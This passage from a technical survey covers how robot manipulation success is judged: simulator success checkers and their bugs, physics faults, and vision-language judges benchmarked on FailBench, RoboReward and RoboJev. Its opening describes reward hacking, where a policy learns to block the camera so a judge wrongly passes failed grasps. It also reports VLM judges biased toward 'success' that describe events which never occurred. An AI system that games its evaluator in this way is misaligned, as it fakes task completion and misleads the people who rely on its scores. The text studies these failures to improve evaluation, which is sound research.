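Training may also shift the proportions further towards blocking the camera. If a real grasp succeeds only half the time but blocking the camera gets passed by the judge almost every time, blocking earns nearly twice the reward, so training will favour it. If the judge instead passed a random 1% of failures, a failed grasp would earn only 0.01 on average, however it failed, and training would still favour real grasps.

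Collecting feedback throughout training helps with some of these problems. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the policies sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes. But if the gripper blocks the view, people who make more comparisons from the same camera will probably repeat the same mistake.

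The method also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which does not account for an error that everyone makes in the same situation. It chooses clips on which several copies of the reward network disagree, so if all the copies have learned to treat a blocked view as a grasp, it is unlikely to select such views for comparison again.

Christiano and colleagues' instructions for a pendulum-balancing task include another possible remedy besides OpenAI's white lines. They told evaluators to prefer a clip with a visible, upright pendulum to one in which they could not see the pendulum, so the agent gained nothing by moving it out of view. That rule is harder to apply to grasping, because the fingers hide the contact in a real grasp too.

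## Simulation experiments with a known outcome

In a simulation, software can check whether a robot is holding an object by reading the simulator state, which the physics engine updates every few milliseconds. Researchers can render images of an attempt, give a judge only those images, and score its verdict against the state. If the gripper hides a cup from the camera, the state still shows whether the cup is touching the shelf.

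The simulator's state is a long list of numbers, though, and someone has to decide which values count as success. The success checker encodes that decision, and its errors distort the score of every judge that researchers compare with it.

### A success checker in code

RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, includes one in which the robot places an object, such as a computer mouse, on a stand. A checker for this task could look like this:

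```
function is_success(state):
    near     = horizontal_distance(object, stand) < 3 cm
    touching = contact(object, stand)
    released = left_gripper_command > 0.8 and right_gripper_command > 0.8
    return near and touching and released
```

The gripper command is a number that the policy raises to open the gripper wider. RoboTwin's own checker for this task has no contact test. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, the researchers made the robot carry a mouse over the stand and then sent the command to open the gripper. On the next physics step, the checker returned success while the mouse was still between the fingers, 21 cm above the stand. The benchmark ends an attempt at the first success, so that verdict was final.

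The contact test would reject this attempt, but the rule could still give wrong results in other cases. If the robot holds the mouse against the stand and sends the opening command, all three conditions are true before the fingers have moved. If the policy opens the gripper only to 0.7, the checker returns failure even when the mouse sits on the stand and the arm has left. The researchers found this error in a task with a cup and a coaster. A mouse tipping off the edge can also pass, because the rule checks only a single instant. In three tasks where the robot presses a bell, an alarm clock or a stapler, the simulator wrongly reported contact across air gaps of up to 2 cm.

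The researchers' repaired checkers replace the gripper command with a test of whether the fingers exert force on the object. They also require success to last one second.

### Sixty-one defects in three benchmarks

The researchers searched for such errors in 142 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 (which simulates kitchen work) and RoboDojo (which pairs simulated tasks with real ones). In a false success, which they call a "phantom success", the checker credits an attempt that does not fulfil the instruction, perhaps because the robot did only part of the task or only passed through an accepted state. In a false failure, which they call a "silent failure", the robot fulfils the instruction, but the checker rejects its route or end state. The standard in both cases is the judgment of a person who reads the instruction and looks at the scene.

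A language model wrote down what each instruction required and, separately, what the checker's code accepted. Where the two differed, it proposed up to four states per task that the checker might misjudge, built them in the simulator and ran the original checker. A VLM then judged images of each state from several cameras without access to the code.

A defect counted only if the pictures clearly showed that the checker was wrong, the verdict came from the benchmark's unmodified code, and the state was reachable under simulated physics, which ruled out objects floating in mid-air. Several states that exposed the same flaw in one task counted as one defect.

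Of 568 proposed states, 183 produced the predicted verdict. Visual review and the removal of duplicates left 61 defects.

| | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 31 | 18 | 12 | 61 |
| False successes | 20 | 17 | 3 | 40 |
| False failures | 11 | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| Tasks with a defect | 25 | 13 | 11 | 49 |

In 17 cases the checker did not test for something the instruction required, such as shaking a bottle after lifting it. In 15 it required something the instruction did not mention. For example, one RoboDojo checker rejects a figure 8 turned by 180 degrees, although it looks the same. Another 16 defects came from relying on indirect signals such as the gripper command, and 10 came from loose geometry, such as counting a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside it. In the last three, the checker gave its verdict too early.

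Two people confirmed all 61 defects and found no valid defects in a sample of 50 rejected states. However, because a defect must be clear from pictures, the search misses errors that cameras cannot show, such as a checker that accepts a part a millimetre short of its seat. Exact positions should be most useful in those cases.

The researchers then ran released policies and scored the same attempts with the original and repaired checkers. The repaired checkers lowered success rates by 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points on RoboTwin and by up to 3.8 on RoboCasa365, and raised them by 0.9 to 9.1 on RoboDojo. The ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks. The largest change, from 30.0% to 39.1%, was ten attempts out of about 110. On RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, they tested only tasks with known defects, so scores on the full benchmarks would probably change less.

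Success rates changed much more on some individual tasks than on average. In the bell task, the X-VLA policy dropped from 95% to 20% because it usually stopped above the bell without touching it. Another policy, π0.5, fell to 0%, while LingBot-VA kept all of its successes. The checker's error rate therefore depended on the policy, and a camera judge's error rate can too.

### Tolerances, masses and false contacts

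Checker errors are more likely to change a ranking when the policies perform similarly. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, compared π0.5 with three accelerated variants that approximate its computations. Some variants had scored higher than the original, which was suspicious because the approximation adds no new ability. A manual audit of seven benchmarks found 22 bugs and four design limitations.

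In one task, the robot has to scan an object. With a sideways tolerance of 25 mm, the original policy succeeded in 31% of attempts and a variant called ProbeFlow in 36%. At 50 mm, the original succeeded in 58% and ProbeFlow in 50%. The instruction gives no tolerance, so it does not determine which ranking is right. With 100 attempts per policy, these differences could also be due to chance.

In another task, a robot had to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. One variant knocked the bottle off the table instead, and the checker counted a success when the bottle rolled into the accepted region. Judging from the final frame alone would produce the same error. After Chen and colleagues required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle fell, that variant's success rate dropped from 28% to 22%, while the original's stayed at 24%.

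Some bugs made success almost impossible. In the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, the instruction was to turn on a stove, but the checker required it to be off. Fixing bugs in that benchmark raised the original policy's success rate on one group of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2%.

Success in simulation, even when checked correctly from exact object positions, is weak evidence that a robot can do the real task if the simulated objects behave unlike real ones. RoboTwin's hammer weighed 1 g, whereas Chen and colleagues give 600 g for a real one. Correcting object masses in the hammer task cut the original policy's success rate from 79% to 27%.

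A physics engine error can also undo a success. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a RoboTwin attempt in which LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one physics step of 4 ms, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s and it flew out. PhysX, the physics engine, had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall and pushed the two apart. In attempts with the same fault, the typical false overlap was about 2 cm.

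The checker correctly detected that the can was outside the basket. A camera judge would presumably give the same verdict, since a video shows the can flying but not what launched it. Comparing the two verdicts would therefore not reveal the error, and the benchmark would count the failure against the policy.

False contacts occurred in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on five container tasks. After Zhou and colleagues corrected the PhysX threshold that caused them, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before. Its success rate barely changed on 39 other tasks. The fault was much rarer in two benchmarks that use another engine, MuJoCo, with 7 cases in 700 attempts. In another benchmark, RoboLab, some objects stayed stuck to a fully open gripper or passed through it. A checker that treats an open gripper as proof of release would misjudge those attempts.

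Some evidence suggests that better physics brings simulated results closer to real ones. Five policies ranked in the same order in the repaired engine as on a real robot, while a different policy came first in the released engine, but five policies is a small sample. On RoboDojo, removing the faulty attempts did not change the order of eight policies. The Spearman correlation between that order and the order on real robots therefore remained 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings.

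### False successes in joint data and final images

Bedi used simulator state to find out what evidence could overturn a success the robot had already logged. A scripted controller performed two tasks with ALOHA, a two-armed robot: passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg into a socket.

The failures in Bedi had physical causes and were not created by changing labels. Software shifted and rotated the object slightly before each attempt and varied its friction between 0.15 and 0.9, which made some attempts fail. The shifts and rotations were 1.5 cm and 15° for the cube, and 0.5 cm and 5° for the insertion task.

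Each attempt had two labels. The robot logged a success using a simple rule based only on proprioception, its readings of its own joints. The true outcome came from the object's position relative to its target. Bedi kept 500 logged successes per task and found that 238 transfers (47.6%) and 159 insertions (31.8%) had failed. These shares depend on the chosen disturbances and on how loose the robot's rule was, so they do not estimate how often real robots log false successes.

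Bedi then trained two classifiers to separate the real successes from the false ones. The first used 39 statistics about how fast the twelve arm joints moved during the attempt. The second used the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in pixels in the final image. Each test set contained 150 attempts.

| Share recognised | Joint data | Final image |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer: false successes | 97.2% | 98.6% |
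| Cube transfer: real successes | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Peg insertion: false successes | 64.6% | 93.8% |
| Peg insertion: real successes | 81.4% | 99.0% |

For the cube, the classifiers differed by one false success in the test set. For the peg, the image classifier caught 45 of the 48 false successes and the joint classifier caught 31. Bedi attributes the cube result to the changed load on the arm and regards the cube's false successes as ordinary failures that a loose rule had mislabelled. There was no measurable difference in performance between the joint classifier and a version with added force data.

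The joint results are fragile. In the first 100 steps of the transfer task, the speed measure averaged 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones. This small gap gave a Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the spread within the groups) of 0.99 only because the simulator adds no sensor noise and the attempts within each group are nearly identical. Random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 in this measure would reduce *d* to about 0.1. In the next 100 steps the gap was 0.007, and the same error would leave *d* at about 0.6.

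Bedi therefore treats the joint results as upper bounds for real robots. The scripted controller is another reason for caution, because it steers towards the peg's true position, so the joint movements partly reveal how far the peg had been shifted. A learned policy's movements might not reveal this.

The image result for the peg corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.96. Sampling error aside, the bound from the earlier section on geometry implies that little information about the outcome was missing from the final images. But these were clean rendered images in which software could find the object by its colour, and all the failed insertions were of the same kind. Bedi did not measure how much of the object the grippers covered, so the experiment does not show how well the method works under occlusion.

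Bedi calls these false successes "silent failures", whereas the checker audit uses that term for false failures.

### Vision-language models against simulator labels

Bedi's classifiers learned from labelled attempts at the same task. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, tested a VLM, Qwen3-VL, without such training. They had it judge about 10,000 attempts from each of four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, and compared its judgments with the simulator's labels.

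The VLM did well on three groups. On the fourth, called Goal, it recognised only 24.5% of the successes, and 39% of the attempts it passed were failures according to the simulator. Wang and colleagues accepted a success only when at least four of the VLM's five answers agreed. This rule may explain some of the missed successes, but it should have reduced the number of failures that passed. A second model, trained on robot data that included LIBERO, did even worse on Goal.

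Wang and colleagues do not explain the drop. The VLM may have misread the attempts, or the checker may have required something that the instruction or the video did not make clear. Someone would have to inspect the disagreements to find out.

Navasardyan and colleagues compared how thirteen judges scored on simulated and real attempts in FailBench, whose two simulated sources also take their labels from success checkers. The judges' rankings were almost identical (Spearman correlation 0.95), and their scores averaged 1.3 percentage points higher in simulation.

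Navasardyan and colleagues also report that scores vary less in simulation (variance 0.0089) than on real attempts (0.0135), and conclude that simulation can mask performance gaps. However, the published averages for the thirteen judges vary more in simulation (0.0089) than on real attempts (about 0.0074). The reported 0.0135 is close to the variance of all the individual scores on the real sources, which also includes differences in difficulty between those sources.

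The rankings agree less well for a single source. On SimplerEnv, one of the two simulated sources, Qwen3-VL-8B was the best judge, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 against 0.72 for Gemini 3 Flash. On real recordings, Gemini averaged 0.76 and Qwen 0.68, so choosing between them by SimplerEnv score would have lowered balanced accuracy on real attempts by eight points.

The simulated and real halves of FailBench differ in their tasks and camera views as well as in realism. Every simulated attempt is shown from one external camera, while several real sources supply two or three views. FailBench can therefore show that the rankings on the two halves are similar, but not how a judge's verdict would change if the same attempt took place on a real robot.

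### Choosing between a checker and a camera judge

A checker has an advantage when the gripper covers the evidence, because it reads the contact directly. It also takes little compute to run. Wan and colleagues compare judges partly by the resources a verdict requires, how early it arrives and how often one can request it. A checker can return a verdict at every physics step, while a VLM needs rendered images and a new run of the model each time.

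A VLM judging from camera images can use the instruction as written, so nobody has to translate "on the stand" into centimetres and gripper commands. It could reject the mouse hanging 21 cm above the stand even though no programmer had foreseen that case. But its judgment still depends on a tolerance for how far off-centre the mouse may be, and that tolerance may vary with the camera or the wording of the question.

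Researchers can run both the simulator's success rule and a visual judge, then inspect the attempts on which they disagree. This would catch many badly written rules, as long as the images show the relevant evidence. It would miss an attempt in which the physics engine wrongly threw a can out of the basket, because both verdicts would be "failure".

The simulator state remains the better reference for measuring occlusion, provided that people have tested the checker on incomplete attempts and on unusual but valid ones. Researchers can also render the same simulated attempt with the gripper visible and then invisible, which is impossible with a real camera. If a judge answers consistently when shown the same image repeatedly, any systematic change in its verdicts between the two versions must come from the gripper's presence in the image, including the parts of the object it hides.

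## Benchmarks of vision-language judges on recorded attempts

Recordings of real attempts have no simulator state, so the outcome labels used to test a judge must come from another source, usually a person. Robotics groups have published many thousands of labelled recordings. In a typical benchmark, the judge receives the instruction and images from a finished attempt, and researchers compare its verdict with the label.

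### Fourteen sources, thirteen judges

For FailBench, published in September 2026, Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 collections and kept fourteen that showed complete attempts, supplied outcome labels and added a new robot, kind of task or type of failure. Two of the fourteen were simulated. From these collections they drew 2,197 attempts, of which 1,176 were failures and 1,021 were successes. They kept the original labels but checked about a quarter of the attempts by hand, replacing any attempt whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

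Most earlier benchmarks came from a single group that also constructed the failures, so a judge could score well by recognising traces of how the group made them. In FailBench, three quarters of the failures were unplanned and happened while a policy or a person controlled the robot.

Judges that could process video received the video, and the others received 32 evenly spaced frames. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over thirteen of the fourteen sources, leaving out one that contains only failures. It also shows results for the hardest source, assembly work, and the easiest, mistakes that people staged while steering a robot.

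| Judge | Type | Average | Assembly | Staged mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-4-31B | general | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | general | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | general | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | general | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Guardian | failure detection | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| RoboReward-8B | failure detection | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
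| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | robotics | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| ViFailback-8B | failure detection | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | robotics | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | general | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| RoboFAC-7B | failure detection | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | failure detection | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The top two models, Gemini and Gemma, are effectively tied. When Navasardyan and colleagues reran them with settings that reduce randomness, Gemini averaged 0.773 and Gemma 0.768. Gemini's score on one source of 300 attempts rose from 0.60 to 0.655 between the two runs, so a gap of a few points on a single source means little.

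In the assembly recordings, people steer a robot arm to fit parts onto a standard test board and remove them. No judge scored above 0.60 in the main test, although Gemma reached 0.61 in the second run. With only 124 attempts, the sampling error on such a score is about ±0.09.

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that judges do well when they can tell the outcome from which object moved, and perform close to chance when it depends on contact. The assembly result fits this explanation but cannot establish it. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that the judges may also lack knowledge of the board or struggle with small, precisely fitted parts. They did not sort the attempts by the evidence each required, so their wider claim is based on examples they inspected by hand.

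Combining judges helped little. A majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. Excluding two judges that the researchers describe as answering "failure" almost regardless of the input, all eleven remaining judges were wrong on the same 59 attempts, or just under 3%. Eleven judges guessing independently would all be wrong on only one attempt in 2,048, so the low figure doesn't show that the outcome is visible in the images of the other 97%.

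### The bias toward success

Navasardyan and colleagues looked for the causes of judges' errors by reading some of the reasoning that Gemma wrote before its verdicts. They present the analysis as informal. It followed no fixed protocol, covered a small share of the errors and drew mainly on this one model.

Gemma's reasoning often identified the doubtful point but still concluded "success". For a failed attempt to stack objects, the reasoning ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another case, the reasoning raised but did not answer the question of whether a toy was in a drawer or only at the opening, and Gemma judged the attempt successful. It also judged attempts successful when a bowl meant to receive something stayed upside down throughout.

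Some of the reasoning described things that had not happened. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple after about 63 seconds and the bowl remained empty, but Gemma's verification step described the apple as inside the bowl. In another, Gemma judged that the gripper held some grapes because one camera view suggested it, although two other views showed them on the table.

In the one source made up entirely of failures, Gemini recognised 40% of the 30 scripted kitchen attempts as failures, GPT-4o 53% and Gemma 73%. RoboReward-8B recognised none of them, and RoboFAC-7B recognised all of them. Without successes for comparison, these figures do not show whether a judge is biased toward one answer or unable to read the images. However, the judges differ so much that correcting all of them toward "failure" would make some worse.

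### Specialised judges and their base models

Researchers usually build a specialised judge by further training a general VLM, its base model, on robot successes and failures. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five such judges with their base models using the same prompts and images. All five judges scored lower on average than their base models, although two of the gaps are too small to matter.

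| Specialised judge | Its score | Base model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Guardian's overall score on FailBench was close to its base model's only because the benchmark includes two sources from the group that developed Guardian. On the other eleven sources, Guardian scored 0.596 and the base model scored 0.639.

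Unbalanced test sets made some specialised judges look much better than they were. RoboFAC-7B has a published accuracy of 80.6% on 1,204 real attempts, but 960 of those (79.7%) were failures. On 60 balanced attempts from the same collection, Navasardyan and colleagues found that it recognised all 30 failures but only 2 of the 30 successes. A judge with those rates would score (960 + 244 × 2/30)/1,204 = 81.1% on the original test, although its balanced accuracy is only 0.53. The test set published with ViFailback is also unbalanced, with 445 failures and 55 successes, so a judge that always answers "failure" would score 89%. The general model that ViFailback builds on scored 90% on it.

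Further training can still help in conditions close to the training data. In *Scaling Cross-Environment Failure Reasoning Data for Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained Guardian on more than 30,000 examples, many made by turning successes into failures. In simulation they altered the robot's actions, for instance by leaving the gripper open. For real recordings they changed the instruction or replaced the final image with the first, so that nothing seemed to have happened.

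Guardian correctly judged whether a robot had completed a step in 86% of cases on one set of real recordings that was not part of its training, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. On a second set, Guardian scored 85% and GPT-4o scored 79%, and on a third both scored 77%. These are plain accuracies on sets of 140 to 357 examples.

Pacaud and colleagues also had Guardian check a real robot's plans and steps as it worked, with up to three retries after a detected failure. Over three tasks, the robot succeeded in 34 of 60 normal attempts without a checker and 44 of 60 with Guardian. When people moved or swapped objects during the attempt, it succeeded in 9 of 60 without a checker and 38 of 60 with Guardian. Using the base model as the checker, without Guardian's additional training, raised successes to 25 in the disturbed attempts but lowered them to 28 in the normal ones. The researchers attribute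 this drop to the base model's poor ability to tell success from failure.

Grislain and colleagues trained I-FailSense on a narrower kind of error. They paired recordings of successful attempts with the wrong instruction, such as "lift the blue block" for a robot lifting a red one. They report 90% accuracy in simulation and 74% on real recordings after some extra training. FailSense-Calvin-3B, a model from the same family, scored 0.50 in FailBench. When Pacaud and colleagues retrained I-FailSense on their own data, its accuracy rose from 43% to 76% on one real test set but only from 47% to 55% on another. The range of training examples evidently affects accuracy but doesn't fully explain it.

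*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ARMOR, a model that revises its verdict over several rounds, each time receiving the video along with its previous verdict and explanation. It produces several of these sequences of revisions and keeps the one in which it is most confident. The largest improvement in failure detection that Qi and colleagues report over earlier methods is 30%. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, some of the recordings come from warehouse robots and are not public, which makes the results harder to check independently.

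Guardian was slightly more accurate when trained to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This version averaged 83% on execution failures, compared with 80% for one trained to give only the answer, but it took 4.3 seconds per example instead of 0.68. Pacaud and colleagues found no such benefit from a method that prompts GPT-4o to question itself about the video. On one test set, that method lowered accuracy from 79% to 66%.

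In FailBench, Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, which suggests that unusually brief reasoning did not cause its errors. Difficult attempts may cause both longer reasoning and more errors. Navasardyan and colleagues state in the abstract that more reasoning effort does not reduce the bias toward success, but they report no experiment in which they varied the effort.

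### A score from one to five

Judges can also grade an attempt instead of passing or failing it. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means no relevant change, 2 a small one, 3 partial completion, 4 a result that misses one minor requirement, and 5 full completion. In simulated reinforcement learning, policies trained with learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's true rewards. A learned pass/fail reward worked considerably worse.

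Lee and colleagues' benchmark contains 2,831 real attempts. One thousand come from RoboArena, where people had scored robot policies as they performed tasks, and the rest come from a large collection of successful demonstrations. To create lower-scoring examples from the demonstrations, they kept the video and changed the instruction, or cut the video off early. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. One person checked each test example.

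The measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the label. RoboReward-8B, a Qwen3-VL model trained on similar data, had the lowest error of 22 models.

| Model | All sources | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
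| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.917 | 1.058 |

RoboReward-8B improved on its base model by 0.234 on the demonstration sources but by only 0.079 on RoboArena, where the failures occurred naturally. Most of its gain therefore came on examples constructed in the same way as its training data. GPT-5 mini may also have had an advantage, because Lee and colleagues used it to plan the altered instructions and to reject constructed examples with doubtful scores. But it also did better than GPT-5 on RoboArena, so this cannot fully explain its lead over GPT-5.

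Gemini 3 Flash came twelfth here but was the best judge in FailBench. On 100 clips that FailBench took from the RoboReward benchmark, Gemini had a balanced accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.71 for RoboReward-8B. Part of the reason may be that RoboReward measures the mean error of a judge's scores, while FailBench measures how accurately the judge tells success from failure. If every attempt in a set deserves a 3, a judge that scores them all 1 has the same large mean error as one that scores them all 5, but the first correctly marks them as failures and the second wrongly marks them as successes.

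In one attempt, a robot instructed to pull out a drawer missed the handle, its arm collapsed to the right, and the drawer stayed shut. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data, gave this attempt 5 out of 5. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the video, it correctly listed the box, the handle and the containers in the background, but added that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. In another attempt, the robot did open the drawer, but the model gave it 2 out of 5, and its description stopped with the gripper in front of the handle. The model also gave full marks to an attempt in which the robot was still holding a toy above a towel.

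Such errors affect what a robot learns. Lee and colleagues trained a policy on two real-world tasks, repeating the training with different sources of reward, and tested it in 20 trials per task. Before this training, the policy moved a toy onto a towel in 5% of trials and opened a drawer in 10%. Those rates rose to 75% and 90% with rewards from a person, 50% and 80% with RoboReward-8B, and 10% and 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

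### Newer models and unfamiliar labs

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are newer than the strongest judges in FailBench and RoboReward. *RoboJev*, a single-author paper by the independent researcher Chen, reported scores for both models on two tests in October 2026. The first test uses 268 attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost arm that was also in the RoboJev model's training data. Eighty of these attempts show two tasks that were not in the model's robot training data. The second test uses 459 attempts from labs and robots that were absent from that data.

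| Judge | Images | Familiar robot | Two new tasks, familiar robot | Unseen labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 10 frames | 95.2% | 92.5% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's base model | 10 frames | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 frames | 93.3% | 96.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 frames | 92.8% | 96.3% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 frames | 91.9% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 frames | 92.5% | 88.8% | 74.4% |
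| Robometer-4B | whole video | 67.7% | not given | 59.8% |

As in FailBench, the specialised judge, RoboJev, lost its advantage outside its training data. Its balanced accuracy was seven points higher than its base model's on the familiar robot but about one point lower in unseen labs.

The comparison with the commercial models is less fair because they received fewer images. On the familiar robot, RoboJev also got the last frame from two additional cameras. Extra frames may account for some of the difference, since the base model scored 77.4% in unseen labs with four frames and 79.4% with ten, although the prompt wording also changed. Even with the extra images, RoboJev's lead over Astra on the familiar robot was within the statistical uncertainty.

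Chen also looked at the test sets while developing RoboJev, and so may have made choices that happened to suit those sets. Astra and Sol had helped label about a fifth of the training attempts, so RoboJev learned partly from the models it was compared with. One of eight groups accounts for nearly half of the attempts from unseen labs, and a different mix could change the ranking.

A third test set consists of 135 videos uploaded by the public. RoboJev judged 93.3% correctly and Opus 94.1%, a difference of one video. But Chen left out the 65 videos marked as ambiguous, so this set includes only attempts with a clear outcome.

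These results do not show how much judges have improved since Gemini 3 Flash. FailBench and RoboJev both took attempts from Robometer's collection for testing on unfamiliar robots. Gemini scored 0.83 on FailBench's selection, while Astra scored 0.78 on Chen's. But FailBench chose its 120 attempts after removing those labelled as partial progress, duplicates from wrist cameras and attempts by a robot with a moving camera, so its selection may have been easier.

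### What a stricter threshold costs

Robometer-4B's results show why the threshold matters. The model is trained to estimate progress and rank attempts, not to give a final verdict. In Chen's test on unseen labs, it had an AUROC of 0.818 but a balanced accuracy of only 59.8% at a threshold of 0.5. The formula from the section on geometry, ½ + TV − ½TV², also gives an upper limit on AUROC if TV is replaced by the largest difference, at any threshold, between the share of successes passed and the share of failures passed. An AUROC of 0.818 requires a difference of at least 0.40, so a different threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of about 70% or more on the same attempts.

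Choosing a probability threshold for counting an attempt as a success requires labelled attempts from the place where the judge will work. RoboJev's probabilities were fairly accurate on the familiar robot, differing from the actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on average. In unseen labs the difference was 15 points, and the probabilities were often too low. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore reject more successes there than on the familiar robot. Chen recommends checking the threshold against local labels.

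A strict threshold, such as the 0.8 in the training method VLAW, helps keep failures out of the training data but also rejects real successes. Suppose a judge has an AUROC of 0.89, like RoboJev in unseen labs, and its scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. Among 100 attempts with 20 successes, stricter thresholds would have these effects:

| Failures passed | Successes recognised | Accepted attempts: real + false | Real share |
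|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 81% | 16.1 + 15.4 | 51% |
| 10% | 67% | 13.5 + 8.0 | 63% |
| 5% | 54% | 10.7 + 4.0 | 73% |
| 1% | 28% | 5.5 + 0.8 | 87% |

When attempts are easy to collect, it may be reasonable to discard half the successes to get cleaner training data. But discarding successes would make a success rate in a results table misleadingly low. At the strictest setting, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would be reported as succeeding about 6% of the time.

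No threshold can separate a failure from a success that looks exactly the same, because both get the same score.

### Robot, task and camera change together

Comparing a judge's scores across FailBench sources does not show the effect of occlusion or viewpoint, because the sources differ in robot, task, cameras and kind of failure. Among the thirteen sources with both successes and failures, the average score of all judges was about 0.64 on those with one camera view and about 0.60 on those with several. The assembly recordings have three views and probably score low because of the task, while the staged mistakes have one view and are easy to spot, so this difference is not evidence that extra cameras make judgments worse.

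The same applies to timing. Average scores on the two sources that provide only start and end images were about the same as on those with video, but their tasks also differ. To isolate either effect, researchers have to change the images while keeping the attempts the same. Navasardyan and colleagues did this by cropping the images to the part that decides the outcome, which raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points.

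The sources also define failure differently. For one source, FailBench counts an attempt as a failure if any frame is labelled abnormal, so an attempt could still count as a failure if the robot drops an object and recovers. In another, 61 of the 67 failures are attempts that ran out of time.

All three benchmarks probably contain fewer unclear outcomes than ordinary robot recordings do. FailBench leaves out the middle grades of several sources, such as "suboptimal" and "partial progress", and RoboJev's accuracy figures leave out the ambiguous videos. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to check examples for RoboReward, they instructed it to reject any that didn't show key details needed to judge success. That rule removes many of the attempts in which the gripper hides the object or the camera is in the wrong place.

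## Comparisons of camera views

Researchers can measure how much a camera's position matters by judging the same attempts from different cameras, or from one camera and then from several. At least two groups have done this, one with a VLM judge and the other with an alarm for surgical robots.

### What each camera shows

For a task such as putting a cup on a shelf or a tray, the usual camera positions have these strengths and weaknesses:

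| Camera | Shows well | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| External, in front | Which object moved, and how high it is | Distance from the camera, and anything behind the arm |
| External, at the side | Whether the cup is over the shelf or in front of it | Left-right position along the shelf |
| Overhead | Position on a table or tray | Height, and anything under the hand or an upper shelf |
| Wrist | The object and small gaps near the fingers | The rest of the scene, and contact hidden by the object itself |

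A wrist camera usually gets closest to the object. With the focal length used earlier, a 2 mm gap spans 1.2 pixels from 1 m away and 6 pixels from 20 cm. But the policy determines where the camera points. The last frames show the cup from close up if the arm backs straight away from the shelf, and may show only the table if it swings back to its resting position. The same camera can therefore give a judge good evidence about one policy and almost none about another.

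### Ways to combine views

The simplest method is to put the images from all cameras into one prompt and have the VLM compare them. Navasardyan and colleagues did this for the six FailBench sources with more than one view. Unless the prompt states where the cameras are, the VLM must infer their positions from the images.

Another method is to get a separate verdict for each view and combine the verdicts with a fixed rule, such as a majority vote. Anyone can then check which camera led to the answer, but the judge can't use one image to clear up a doubt about another.

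A language model can also merge written descriptions of the views. *More Views, More Problems?* (Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi, 2026) tested this on tools and 3D-printed copies of tools, using photographs taken from many sides by a camera on a robot arm. A VLM described each picture, and GPT-4.1 merged the descriptions. The merged text was generally more accurate than the average single description, but less accurate than the one from the best view, which the researchers chose by comparing the descriptions with the correct answer. With the printed objects, merging could cause serious errors, such as identifying a wing nut as a boat propeller. The experiment did not test judgments of task success, but a judge that merges written reports could make the same kind of mistake.

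In learned fusion, a neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and bases one output on the features from all cameras. The network can learn which camera to rely on for a given task, but it may need new training data when someone moves a camera.

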